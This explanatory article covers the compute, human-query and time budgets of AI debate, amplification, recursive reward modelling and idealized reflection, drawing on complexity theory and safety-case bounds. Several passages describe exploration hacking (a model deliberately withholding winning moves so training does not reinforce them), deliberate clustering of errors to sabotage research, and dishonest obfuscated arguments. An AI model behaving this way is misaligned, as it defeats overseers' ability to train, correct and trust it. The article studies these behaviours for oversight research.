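# Time and compute budgets in debate, iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling and idealized reflection

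## The proposals and the resources they spend

Scalable oversight is the area of AI alignment research that studies how to supervise AI systems on work too hard or too long for people to check unaided. Developers train most current systems partly on human feedback. A person rates the system's outputs, and training pushes the system towards outputs that earn high ratings. This method fails once the person can no longer tell good work from bad. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, described such tasks as "beyond human scale" and gave economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) frames the problem as whether a bounded overseer can evaluate and steer a more capable system while using substantially fewer resources than that system does.

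Checking time is already scarce in practice. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) set groups of AI agents to work on optimization theory and physical science without giving them any scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced more notes, drafts and proofs than the two researchers could review, and they estimate that a full review would take months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked.

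### Four ways to stretch human judgment

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two AI systems (the debaters) answer a question and then take turns attacking each other's answers. A person or weaker model (the judge) picks the winner. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to assess that last point, rather than everything one might say about the two places. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

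In iterated amplification, a person breaks a question that is too big to answer alone into subquestions, gives those to copies of the current model and combines the answers. Developers then train the model to imitate this whole team, and the person uses copies of the improved model in the next round. Christiano and colleagues write that, if all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the person. Such a team is close to HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), an imagined tree of people who can each pass questions to further copies of the tree.

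A reward model learns from a user's feedback to score an agent's behaviour. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) suggested recursive reward modelling, in which agents trained this way on simpler tasks help the user judge the next, more capable agent. For example, a user training an agent to write novels would rely on assistants that summarize the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. Leike and colleagues assumed that evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it for many of the tasks that matter, and they left open whether one assistant's mistakes grow into larger mistakes in the agent it helps to train.

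Schemes based on idealized reflection would have an AI system act on what people would endorse after thinking under ideal conditions. John Rawls's reflective equilibrium is a related idea in moral philosophy. A person starts with considered judgments, which are those made while well informed, calm and with nothing to gain, compares them with general principles, and revises both until they agree. In the wide version, the person also weighs every plausible principle and all the relevant arguments. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied a similar idea to all of humanity, proposing that a powerful AI should start from what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had become more the people we wished to be. He gives the example of someone with an elaborate plan of ropes and sticks for reaching a banana, who would see and prefer a simpler plan after another week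 of thinking. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to specify such a goal precisely, but said at the time that he did not think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

### The ideal process and the one that developers run

For all four proposals, the argument for trusting the result is about a deliberation that nobody will carry out in full. For debate, the argument assumes best play, meaning that each debater finds and follows a winning strategy whenever one exists. Irving and colleagues write that such play is "unachievable for any practical system" and that what matters is therefore play close to it. They hope that debaters near the optimum would still try to be honest, but concede that this hope "is far from a solid argument".

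Amplification has a similar gap. The model is supposed to approximate an exponentially large team that is never actually assembled, and each round of training adds one step of splitting a task and recombining the results. For recursive reward modelling, Leike and colleagues observe that unlimited data of the right kind would let a large enough model learn the correct reward function, if only by memorizing it as a table. They leave it to experiment whether people can label enough data on a realistic budget. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reflective Equilibrium* calls the pure form of wide reflective equilibrium "an impossibly demanding method", and Rawls doubted that anyone could reach it.

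A limit guarantee is a promise about what a process does eventually, with no statement of when. A user with a deadline also needs a rate, which is a bound on how far the process can still be from its limit after a given amount of time or computation. Opinion polling has both. The average of a random sample approaches the true figure as the sample grows, and statisticians know how fast, so a pollster can attach a margin of about three percentage points to a sample of a thousand people. Without the rate, the pollster would know that a large enough sample gives an accurate result, but not how large it has to be.

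Limits on computation matter when one of these proposals is used as evidence of safety. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe how a developer might argue that an AI research agent will not sabotage its company's work. They require a debate protocol to reward honesty when both sides play their best responses. They also require efficiency, meaning that this must hold for debaters with realistic limits on computation, so that training can reach that state. They regard it as unclear whether debate works for such debaters.

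### Four budgets and one long report

A budget is the amount of a resource that a procedure may use. Debater computation is the computation used to find and answer arguments. In amplification and reward modelling, the helper models do the corresponding work. Human judgments are people's answers to small questions, and each question is a human-judgment query. The length of the exchange is measured in rounds and words, and deliberation time is how long people get to think.

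Checking an AI-written research report uses all of these. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) note in *DeepFact* that verifying one claim in such a report can take hours and that a report may contain hundreds of claims. At two hours per claim, an unaided reader would need 600 hours to check 300 claims, or fifteen 40-hour weeks.

Suppose the reader's organisation instead has one AI system defend the report and another attack it. The attacker must find a flaw before it can show it to the judge, and some flaws take a lot of computation to find. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers by nine AI research agents and found that the unsupported numbers in them were mostly real values attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run. A simple search for whether a number appears somewhere in the agent's files therefore passes almost all of them. To catch the error, the attacker has to trace the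 number back to the result it is supposed to describe. If the attacker runs out of computation first, the judge never learns of the error. The attacker also cannot assume that every claim it failed to trace is false, since most of the claims that the study's own checker could not certify were traceable after all.

Once an attacker has found the flaw, the human may have very little work left to do. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) describes a report that says Britain's Competition and Markets Authority closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but cites a government page that gives the closing date as 3 November. A human can settle this by looking at the page, which takes one human-judgment query. In that benchmark, 10–20% of the claims in AI-written financial reports could not be verified from their citations. At that rate, a report with 300 claims would have 30 to 60 unverifiable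 ones. A reader may need only one proven error to reject the report, but correcting it means settling every one of those claims, which could take up to 60 queries.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, aim to keep the number of queries to people fixed however long the document is. In their example, a human rater sees only a handful of sentences from a legal contract. During training, the debaters predict what a person would say, and only the judge's queries go to an actual person, so those queries alone determine how much human work is needed.

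Counting queries leaves out text that the debaters write but the judge doesn't read. To defend 300 claims, an AI system may have to give the source and derivation of each, even if the debaters end up disputing only one line. Long debates can also be harder to judge. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the human can follow only three at a time. They suspect that people would make more errors under this limit, although in theory it does no harm.

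Deliberation time is the hardest of the four to separate from the others. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check reports in their own fields, which included hidden test claims whose status the researchers already knew. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. AI systems then challenged the existing verdicts with evidence, and the specialists ruled on each dispute. After four rounds, their accuracy was 90.9%. Four in five of the test claims were unsupported, most likely a much higher share than in an ordinary report, so the scores measure how well the specialists caught mistakes more than how well they confirmed sound claims. The improvement also mixes two budgets, because the specialists looked again and increasingly capable agents searched on their behalf. It is unknown how much extra thinking alone would have improved their accuracy.

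The other proposals would allocate time and compute differently when evaluating the same report. Under amplification, the person would split "Is this report sound?" into questions about sections, then claims, then isolated facts, and would never need to read the whole report. Under recursive reward modelling, much of the human effort would go into training assistants to review the report, such as one that checks whether the experiments ran correctly and another that compares the text with the results. Idealized reflection would rely on what the reader would conclude after studying the report for as long as they liked. Almost all of the resources it calls for are deliberation time, but this deliberation never takes place, so somebody has to predict its outcome.

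### The complexity theory behind the guarantees

Several of the guarantees are theorems of complexity theory, which studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with the size of the input, usually written *n*. Growth is polynomial if it is at most proportional to a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³, and exponential if *n* is in the exponent, as in 2ⁿ. At *n* = 100, a computer that performs a billion steps a second takes a millisecond to finish *n*³ steps and about 40 trillion years to finish 2ⁿ steps.

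A polynomial amount of work can still be impractical, especially when people do it. A report with 300 claims contains 44,850 pairs of claims. A person who spends one minute checking each pair for contradictions needs almost 750 hours, which is longer than the unaided check of the claims themselves, even though the number of pairs grows only with the square of the number of claims.

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Leike and colleagues use the example of finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. A computer can check a proposed trip quickly, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method that always finds one. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. One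 example is perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns. Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE.

Irving and colleagues draw an analogy between these complexity classes and kinds of supervision. P corresponds to questions the human can answer directly, and NP to questions where the human can recognize a good answer. Debate with optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE with a polynomial-time judge. Leike and colleagues also argue by analogy, citing the common belief that P and NP differ to support their assumption that evaluating is easier than producing. This support is loose because the belief concerns the hardest cases of formally defined problems, and writing a research report is not a formally defined problem.

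Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers a question in one step, because human judgment has no formula that a theorem could use. In one version, the oracle may answer the same question differently on different occasions. Some famous theorems about checking a single powerful prover fail when the computation involves an oracle. Their protocols avoid this problem by making two provers compete. They describe each protocol by the debaters' running time, the judge's running time and the number of oracle queries. They don't count the human's thinking time, so checking a date and spending an afternoon on a statistical method each count as one query.

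Big-O notation describes growth and drops constant factors. A quantity that is O(log *n*) is at most some unspecified fixed multiple of the logarithm of *n* once *n* is large enough. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that reading O(log *n*) bits is enough for the judge on any problem that debate can efficiently decide. They also prove a result without big-O notation for computations by a circuit, a network of simple logic gates. There the judge reads log₂(size) + 3 bits, where the size is the number of gates. One debater writes down the value of every gate, and the other names a gate whose value is wrong. The judge reads the name, the value at that gate and the values of its two inputs.

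For a million gates, the explicit bound is 23 bits. A protocol that needed a thousand times log₂ *n* bits would also be O(log *n*), but at *n* = one million the judge would read about 20,000 bits. Neither figure includes the million gate values that the first debater writes down.

A reader can put the following questions to each of the four proposals:

- Who does the computing: the honest debater, its opponent, the judge, or a model that imitates a person?
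- How much computation does the honest side need, and how does that amount grow with the question?
- How many answers must people give, and how much work goes into each?
- How long does the exchange or the reflection run, in rounds, words, hours or years?
- If it stops early, does it return a rougher version of the right answer, no answer, or a wrong answer that looks finished?

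## State the guarantee: what debate promises under best play

The theorem behind debate is about a simplified game in which Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an error-free polynomial-time algorithm. Alice argues that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, and Bob argues that it is no. For any problem in PSPACE, one can design such a judge so that, with polynomially many rounds and best play, Alice wins exactly when the true answer is yes.

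### A debate as a chain of moves and replies

Alice can force a win if there is a first move for her such that, for every reply by Bob, there is a next move for her, and so on until the judge decides in her favour. Logicians write "there is" as ∃ and "for every" as ∀, and call a statement of this form a quantified formula. Here is a small one, in which each letter stands for 0 or 1:

∃a ∀b ∃c: (a = 1 or b = 1) and b ≠ c

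To debate whether it is true, Alice chooses *a*, Bob chooses *b* and Alice chooses *c*. The judge then checks the two conditions.

| Alice's *a* | Bob's *b* | Alice's best *c* | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Alice |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Alice |
| 0 | 0 | none works | Bob |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Alice |

The formula is true because Alice can open with 1 and then choose the opposite of Bob's choice. If she opens with 0, Bob can beat her by replying 0. If both players moved at random, they would satisfy both conditions in only three of the eight possible games, so Alice would lose 62.5% of the time even though the formula is true.

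The judge sees only one game. Suppose it ends with *a* = 1, *b* = 0 and *c* = 1. The judge can confirm that these values meet both conditions, but this proves only that some values meet them. If Alice had to choose *c* before Bob chose *b*, Bob could always win by copying her choice, so the formula with that order (∃a ∃c ∀b) is false. But if Bob played carelessly, that game could end with the same three values, and the judge would wrongly rule for Alice. A win for Alice is therefore evidence for the formula only if Bob would have found a winning reply had one existed.

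### Why polynomially many rounds reach PSPACE

Irving and colleagues derive the theorem from the textbook result that a computer can efficiently translate any problem in PSPACE into a quantified formula of polynomial length. To see why this works, suppose a debate is about a computer program with 100 bits of memory. The memory has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, so within 2¹⁰⁰ steps the program either stops or returns to an earlier state and loops forever.

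Alice claims that the program ends with the answer yes, and she states what the memory contains halfway through the run. If her claim about the answer is false, at least one half of the run must contain an error, and Bob picks one that does. Alice then states the contents at the midpoint of that half, and Bob picks again. After 100 halvings they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. If Alice's original claim is true, she can give the true contents every time, and Bob will never reach a false step.

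Alice's 100 statements of 100 bits each total 10,000 bits, whereas running the program could take 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Debates with polynomially many rounds cannot decide problems outside PSPACE, because a computer can try every possible game in turn, reusing the same memory.

Irving and colleagues use the same halving to count prime numbers. Alice states how many numbers with up to *n* binary digits are prime, and how many of those primes lie in the lower half of the range. Bob names the half with the wrong count, and after about *n* halvings the judge only has to test whether one number is prime. The fastest counting method the paper cites takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, so for 200 binary digits Alice again needs about 2¹⁰⁰ steps to make her opening claim. Bob also needs accurate counts to know which half to challenge.

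The halving argument fails for a process with random steps. A dishonest Alice could choose the random outcomes so that every step looks plausible on its own but the final result is extremely unlikely. For instance, she could report 100 heads in a row from a fair coin. Each toss could have come up heads, so no single step proves that she cheated. Irving and colleagues left open how to debate such questions in a natural way.

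### The theorem as a budget

The theorem limits the judge's computation and the debate's length to polynomial amounts, but doesn't limit the debaters' computation. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding the winning moves in these games, and one can exist only if P equals PSPACE. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that later work gives similar guarantees for debaters with limited computation.

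The theorem also assumes more freedom in choosing the judge than developers have. It allows a different judging algorithm for each problem, whereas developers have to work with human judges, whom they can instruct but not redesign.

The number of moves determines which problems debate can solve. With no moves it can solve problems in P, and with one move by Alice it can solve problems in NP. If Bob can reply, the judge can also settle some questions about what is best. In the holiday example, if the judge can correctly compare any two destinations, Alice can win only by naming the best one, because Bob would answer anything else with a better one.

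Debate with a fixed number of rounds *k* can decide the problems in the *k*-th level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that starts with P and NP and lies inside PSPACE. This argument reaches all of PSPACE only if the number of rounds grows with the size of the question. A developer who caps every debate at six rounds is limited to the sixth level, however powerful the debaters are. Most complexity theorists believe that each level contains problems that the level below does not, but nobody has proved it.

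A debate can also run out of rounds. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who claims, and can show, that the question is too hard to settle in the time available. They imagine a debate of 100 moves about who would win a long board game. Alice says the game will last too long to tell, then plays to delay the result. If Bob can't finish the game within 100 moves, she has supported her claim. The debate then ends without an answer, which is safer than a wrong one. This too depends on good play, since Bob might play badly and fail to finish a game that a stronger player would have won quickly.

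Without best play, debate guarantees only what the judge can check alone. Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, describes this as a drop from PSPACE to NP. If Alice gives the judge a complete solution that passes the check, the solution is correct no matter how she found it. If she offers no solution, the judge learns little, because a stronger debater might have found one.

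### Comparing proposals by complexity class

Hubinger extended this kind of analysis to other alignment proposals. He assumes that the human can solve exactly the problems in P and can consult the model during training, and that the model can be arbitrarily powerful. A proposal "accesses" a complexity class if, for every problem in that class, the human has a strategy that makes any model with optimal training performance answer correctly. In a follow-up post, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, he moved amplification and recursive reward modelling up from PSPACE. The table gives the revised list.

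| Class | Problems in the class | Proposals that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| P | Solvable in polynomial time | Imitating a human |
| PSPACE | Solvable with polynomial memory | Debate |
| EXP | Solvable in exponential time | Amplification with weak HCH, approval-based amplification, recursive reward modelling, market making |
| NEXP | Solutions checkable in exponential time | Debate with cross-examination |
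| R | Solvable by some program that always stops | Amplification with strong HCH, market making with pointers |

In weak HCH, people pass each other ordinary text, while strong HCH also lets them pass pointers to texts of any length. Approval-based amplification has the human score the model's answers instead of supplying answers to imitate. In market making, one model predicts what the human will conclude and another looks for arguments that would change the prediction. Cross-examination penalises a debater for giving inconsistent answers. All the placements are lower bounds, so a proposal might reach further than the table shows.

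The table compares the proposals on unequal budgets. To place amplification in EXP, Hubinger has the human work out each step of a program by asking the model about the step before, all the way back to the start. For a program that runs for 2⁴⁰ steps, that chain is about 1.1 trillion questions long, while a debate that repeatedly halves the run would need only 40 halvings. Debate's place in PSPACE assumes polynomially many rounds, but the hardest problems in EXP include games that can last for exponentially many moves. Amplification therefore ranks above debate partly because its proof uses a much longer chain. Irving and colleagues, who compared the two at polynomial length and depth, expected them to have similar power in theory.

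In the comments on Hubinger's post, one reader pointed out that the analysis limits the human but not the model, which might need exponential time to produce the required answers. Hubinger agreed. Another reader added that if real machines cannot solve problems outside P, they cannot carry out the ideal policies these proposals describe, so arguments about those policies would not show that the trained models are safe.

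Hubinger accepted the main point of this objection but did not think it was necessarily bad for the proposals. He thought it meant that researchers need guarantees that also hold away from the optimum. P describes how computing time grows with the size of a problem, but the objection treats it as a limit on what machines can do at all. As another comment noted, a person can solve a small logic puzzle from an NP-complete family but cannot multiply a trillion numbers, although multiplication is in P. The classification helps show whether the human's limited ability to judge would hold a proposal back even with a perfect model, but it does not predict how good a model developers can build within their budget.

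### How close training can come to best play

Buhl and colleagues set out what a developer would have to show about a model trained through debate. Training must have brought the debaters close to best play, and debaters at that level must give wrong answers in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases. During use, the error rate must stay below a slightly higher level, ε, and the deployment must be able to tolerate that many errors. They concluded in 2025 that the argument was "not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more broadly for justifying systems after development, whereas safety-critical industries use safety cases throughout a system's life.

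Buhl and colleagues take "close to best play" to mean an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain much by switching to any other policy. A developer would need to prove that debaters with realistic computation can reach this equilibrium, and would also need evidence that training has converged, such as diminishing gains from further training. But training can converge to a local equilibrium, where small changes to a debater's policy no longer help but a very different policy would.

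The false version of the small formula, in which Alice chooses *c* before Bob chooses *b*, shows how this can go wrong. Suppose Bob always plays 1. Alice learns to choose *c* = 0 and wins every game, although her claim is false. The results are steady, and the judge checks every game correctly. Bob would win by playing 0, but if he never tries it during training, he never gets rewarded for it.

Bob could miss the winning move by accident, but a capable model might avoid it on purpose. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking, where a model holds back moves that would earn a high reward so that training does not reinforce them. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models to resist reinforcement learning in this way and found that monitoring could detect these simple cases.

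A developer would therefore need an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the debaters are not passing up large rewards. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to get a robust one and call this a major gap. One of their ideas is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further against her. If her reward falls substantially, she was not yet playing well. In the example, this would expose the false claim as soon as Bob tried 0. But if Bob were avoiding that move on purpose, the extra training might change nothing, and Alice would appear to be playing well.

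Training might also fail to settle. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because neither is telling any. One debater then returns to lying and wins for a while. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents such cycles, but Irving and colleagues knew of no theory explaining why self-play should converge reliably to best play.

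Even when a good equilibrium exists, training may take too long to find it. Buhl and colleagues note that a computer can quickly solve some games in which one player commits to a strategy first, if all the strategies fit in a table. They regard this as weak evidence about debate, whose strategies do not fit in a table. They also expect some knowledge to require a lot of argument to defend. For example, a model may have learned from many examples to recognise a promising experiment, and turning that intuition into explicit steps could take a very large tree of arguments.

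Good play must also lead to correct answers. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process that follows every possible argument and asks a simulated human judge about every branch. Debate has to approximately reproduce this process's results, despite obfuscated arguments, and those results have to be true. Random mistakes by judges should average out over training, but shared biases would not. The process could also accept a bad argument that uses a word in different senses in different branches, since a judge who sees only one branch would miss the switch.

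### How many errors a deployment can tolerate

Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI agent that does research in an offline datacentre for 12 hours at a time, replacing one to two weeks of human work. It returns a paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. Debates check every action the agent takes, and the developers retrain it at regular intervals.

Suppose a single decision can cost at most *c* and the developers retrain after every *k* decisions. The sketch gives a bound on the total loss over *T* decisions, compared with a perfectly aligned system:

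O(c·k·√T + c·ε′·T)

The first term comes from the delay before retraining, and the second from errors that debate fails to correct. The bound is a rate, so we can ask when it becomes useful. The table uses *k* = 100 and ε′ = 1%, and sets the unknown big-O constants to one.

| Decisions | Loss from delay | Loss from uncorrected errors | Total as a share of the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000*c* | 100*c* | over 100% |
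| 1 million | 100,000*c* | 10,000*c* | 11% |
| 100 million | 1,000,000*c* | 1,000,000*c* | 2% |

For the first 10,000 decisions, the bound rules out nothing because it exceeds the loss from making every decision as badly as possible. Retraining after every 10 decisions would shorten this period to roughly 100 decisions. The bound never falls below 1% of the worst possible loss, because debate leaves 1% of errors uncorrected.

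A low average loss is not enough if a few bad actions can combine to cause serious harm. Buhl and colleagues write *Z* for the number of bad actions needed to sabotage a piece of research. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions and each has an independent 1% chance of being bad. If *Z* is 15, about 8% of runs will contain enough bad actions. If *Z* is 30, only about two in ten million will.

A system that was trying to cause harm would choose when to make its errors. An average error rate of 1% over 100 runs of 1,000 actions each allows 1,000 bad actions, which the system could concentrate in a single run. Frequent retraining makes this harder, but only for errors that the debates catch. Buhl and colleagues therefore treat every remaining error as part of a deliberate attack, and they require each run to be isolated so that errors cannot build up across runs.

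Their argument does not cover deployments where a single error could be catastrophic, because retraining would come too late. Even a very low error rate may not be enough in those deployments. At one error per million actions, a run of 1,000 actions has a 0.1% chance of an error, but the chance of at least one error across 1,000 such runs is about 63%.

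## Check the debaters' computing power

The best-play theorem assumes that the honest debater can compute for as long as it takes to find a winning reply. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people, who can't compute for that long. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could find the mistake. They called this an obfuscated argument.

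### Debates about icebergs and train tracks

Barnes and Christiano recruited judges online. They kept only those who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. Such judges could follow an argument but would struggle to work out the answer alone. The debaters argued over physics problems about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Someone who did not see the debate explained what each problem meant, so that the debaters would not spend time disputing the wording.

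Early debates failed in ways that new rules could fix. When dishonest debaters dodged questions, the researchers had both sides list their claims, and each round examined one of them. When dishonest debaters changed the meaning of a vague word during the debate, the researchers introduced cross-examination. The opponent may question a copy of the debater from the moment it made a statement, so the copy does not know which part of the argument is now in dispute. People can't be copied, so in human debates a teammate who has seen the debate only up to that moment can answer instead.

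None of these rules stopped obfuscated arguments. The dishonest debater defends a wrong answer by picking a subclaim that would support it and that has about an even chance of being true. The debater asserts that the subclaim is true and that the answer follows from it. At least one of these statements is false, but it is hard to tell which. The debater then defends each of them in the same way, until the error is somewhere in a large tree of plausible statements.

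In formal logic, one can count the false statements exactly. Suppose Alice wants to prove a false statement F. She picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and makes two claims, "A is true" and "if A is true, F is true". If A is false, the first claim is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. Alice then uses further unsettled statements to split both claims in two, and exactly one of the resulting four is false. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 statements, and only one is false. A judge who checks 100 of them at random has less than a 10% chance of finding it.

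Bob knows that F is false, but when the judge asks where the mistake is, he can only reply that each statement has a small chance of being wrong. Alice can make the same complaint about a long, sound argument by Bob. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater vouches for and the other insists is flawed somewhere. Nearly every step the judge checks is correct, whichever side is honest.

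The honest arguments were long too. In two examples from Barnes and Christiano, they had expanded less than half of the tree and already had around 30 statements. The debaters' probabilities for any single statement differed by at most about four percentage points, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a statement to favour the honest side. This is because the scoring rule uses the logarithm of the probability each debater gave, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose Bob puts a statement at 99.9% and Alice puts it at 96%. If the statement is true, Bob gains 0.04 points on Alice, and if it is false, he loses 3.7. The judge has to be about 99% sure the statement is true before Bob comes out ahead on average.

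Honest experts have to depart from the reasoning that led them to a conclusion, so such a departure does not reliably identify an obfuscated argument. A physicist may feel, after many similar problems, that one approach will be clean and another messy. A lay judge cannot check that feeling, so the physicist has to replace it with explicit steps, which makes the honest argument longer and more fragile.

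Barnes and Christiano thought that a dishonest debater could build such arguments for every physics question they had studied. Their result shows that people can use this strategy, but not how often it would succeed, because they give no win rates and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

### Two thousand halvings without finding a factor

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 decimal digits (2,048 binary digits) that the company RSA published as a challenge. It is the product of two large primes. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. Bob can prove her wrong without knowing either factor. One textbook test raises 2 to the power N − 1, where N is the number being tested, and takes the remainder after division by N. If N is an odd prime, the remainder is always 1. For N = 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, although the calculation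 does not reveal that 91 = 7 × 13. For a 2,048-bit number, the test takes about 2,048 squarings, or roughly nine billion single-bit operations, which a computer finishes in well under a second.

Alice replies that the number has no factor up to some value X, and none between X and the number itself. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false. If he could always tell which, he could repeat the question on ever smaller intervals until he found a factor. There are about 2²⁰⁴⁸ candidates, so Alice can halve the interval about 2,048 times before it holds a single number. Even if the debaters look only for the smaller factor, which cannot exceed the square root, she can halve it about 1,024 times. If Bob guesses at each step, his chance of picking the false claim every time is about 1 in 2¹⁰²⁴.

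When both debaters play optimally, the same kind of halving catches a dishonest Alice, because Bob always knows which half contains the error. Here he can show that the whole claim is false, but that doesn't help him choose a half.

Barnes and Christiano did not think that factoring itself would defeat debate. Bob's proof that the primality test works is short enough for the judge to check in full. He might also convince the judge that mistakes in the proof are much easier to find than factors, so that Alice's failure to find a mistake counts against her. They saw no such obvious difference between the honest and dishonest physics arguments.

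The example also depends on Bob being unable to factor the number. The best published method is the number field sieve, whose running time grows roughly as

e^(1.92 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3))

For 2,048 bits this comes to about 2¹¹⁷ steps, ignoring lower-order terms. Trying every candidate up to the square root could take 2¹⁰²⁴ steps. Bob doesn't have to search the branches one by one, so he needs far fewer steps than there are branches.

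Even 2¹¹⁷ steps are out of reach. In September 2026 Stephen Weis used Anthropic's Claude to adapt existing factoring software and factored an 896-bit number in ten days, with about 30 graphics-processor-years of computation spread over many machines (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). According to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks such records, a 2,048-bit number is about 35 billion times harder to factor by the same method, so RSA-2048 would take around a trillion processor-years. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents made attacks on 1,024-bit keys cheaper, but 2,048-bit keys remained secure (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*).

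The picture became less certain in December, when Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that both companies had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They are withholding the methods and did not name the affected systems. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects reactions from specialists, who disagree about whether factoring is affected. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred that the problem lies in 256-bit elliptic curves and that RSA, which relies on factoring, "might" be fine for now. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, told people to assume that both were affected.

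Nobody has published a practical way to factor a 2,048-bit number, but an unreleased model might have one. If Bob had such a method, he could name a factor, and the judge could confirm it with one division.

### Making Alice write out every step

Alice's interval argument works because she never has to write out the bottom of the tree. In doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require her to commit to an explicit procedure that Bob can also run. Some of the procedure's instructions require a human judgment.

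They write a protocol's three costs as (P_time, V_time, q), for each honest debater's running time, the judge's running time and the number of human-judgment queries that the judge makes. The protocol must meet two conditions, for some probabilities c > 1/2 > s:

- If the true answer is yes, an honest Alice wins with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
- If the true answer is no, Alice wins with probability at most s against an honest Bob, whatever she does.

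The dishonest debater may use unlimited computation, while the honest one must win within P_time. This lets us prove, rather than just hope, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If people always answer the same question in the same way, c = 1 and s = 0, so the honest side always wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a version for noisy judgments. A protocol is doubly efficient if P_time is polynomial in the length of the question, V_time is at most linear in that length and in the length of a query, and q grows more slowly than the length of the question, or ideally not at all.

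The table gives their main results for exact judgments. T is the number of steps in the procedure, S is the memory it uses, and *l* is the length of one query.

| Theorem | What the debate settles | Each debater's time | Judge's time | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | The result of a procedure | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
| 5.3, with cross-examination | The result of a procedure | O(T log T) | O(*l* log T) | O(1) |
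| 7.1, with cross-examination | Whether a proposed solution passes a check of T steps | O(T), once they have the solution | O(*l* log T) | O(1) |

O(1) means a fixed number that does not grow with the question. In these protocols the judge needs at most one query per debate.

Theorem 5.1 uses bisection, the halving argument from the best-play theorem. Alice states the memory's contents at each midpoint, and Bob picks a half that contains an error. Once a single step is left, the judge checks that the stated contents have a valid form and that the step is correct. If the step calls for a judgment, the judge asks a person.

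Unlike the earlier theorem, this one shows how much computation an honest debater needs. An honest Alice runs the procedure once and looks up the memory contents she needs. An honest Bob reruns the disputed part in each round, which takes at most T + T/2 + T/4 + ... steps, less than 2T in total. The factor log T accounts for keeping track of positions in memory. For a procedure with about a million steps and 10,000 bits of memory, the debate lasts 20 rounds, the judge reads about 200,000 bits, and a person answers at most one question.

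Cross-examination shortens the exchange and makes the judge's work independent of the procedure's memory. The protocol for Theorem 5.3 has three steps:

1. Alice writes out a transcript with the result of every step.
2. Bob names a step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier entries on which it depends.
3. The judge reads only those entries and checks the step, with at most one query.

If a query is 1,000 bits long, the judge handles about 20,000 bits instead of 200,000, with the unknown constants set to one. The judge never reads the rest of the transcript, so Alice must not be able to adjust her entries to suit Bob's challenge. Asking for the entries from independent copies of her that don't know the challenge prevents this. With a language model, the developer can make such a copy by deleting the earlier messages from the model's context.

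This protocol defeats Alice's false claim about RSA-2048. If the agreed procedure is a primality test, she has to write out the whole test. A false result requires at least one false step, which Bob can find by running the test himself. If the procedure is instead to try every candidate, Alice cannot finish writing the transcript.

Theorem 7.1 covers questions for which Alice must find a solution before anyone can check it. In the paper's example, a researcher asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students and wants a plan for answering the question, a justification of the plan and the results. Bob might object that Alice wrongly excluded a study as flawed, and a human rater would then look at that one study. The time bound applies only after the debaters have the solution. For example, checking a factor of RSA-2048 takes one division, but the theorem does not limit how long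 Alice might need to find it.

### The debaters pay for the whole transcript

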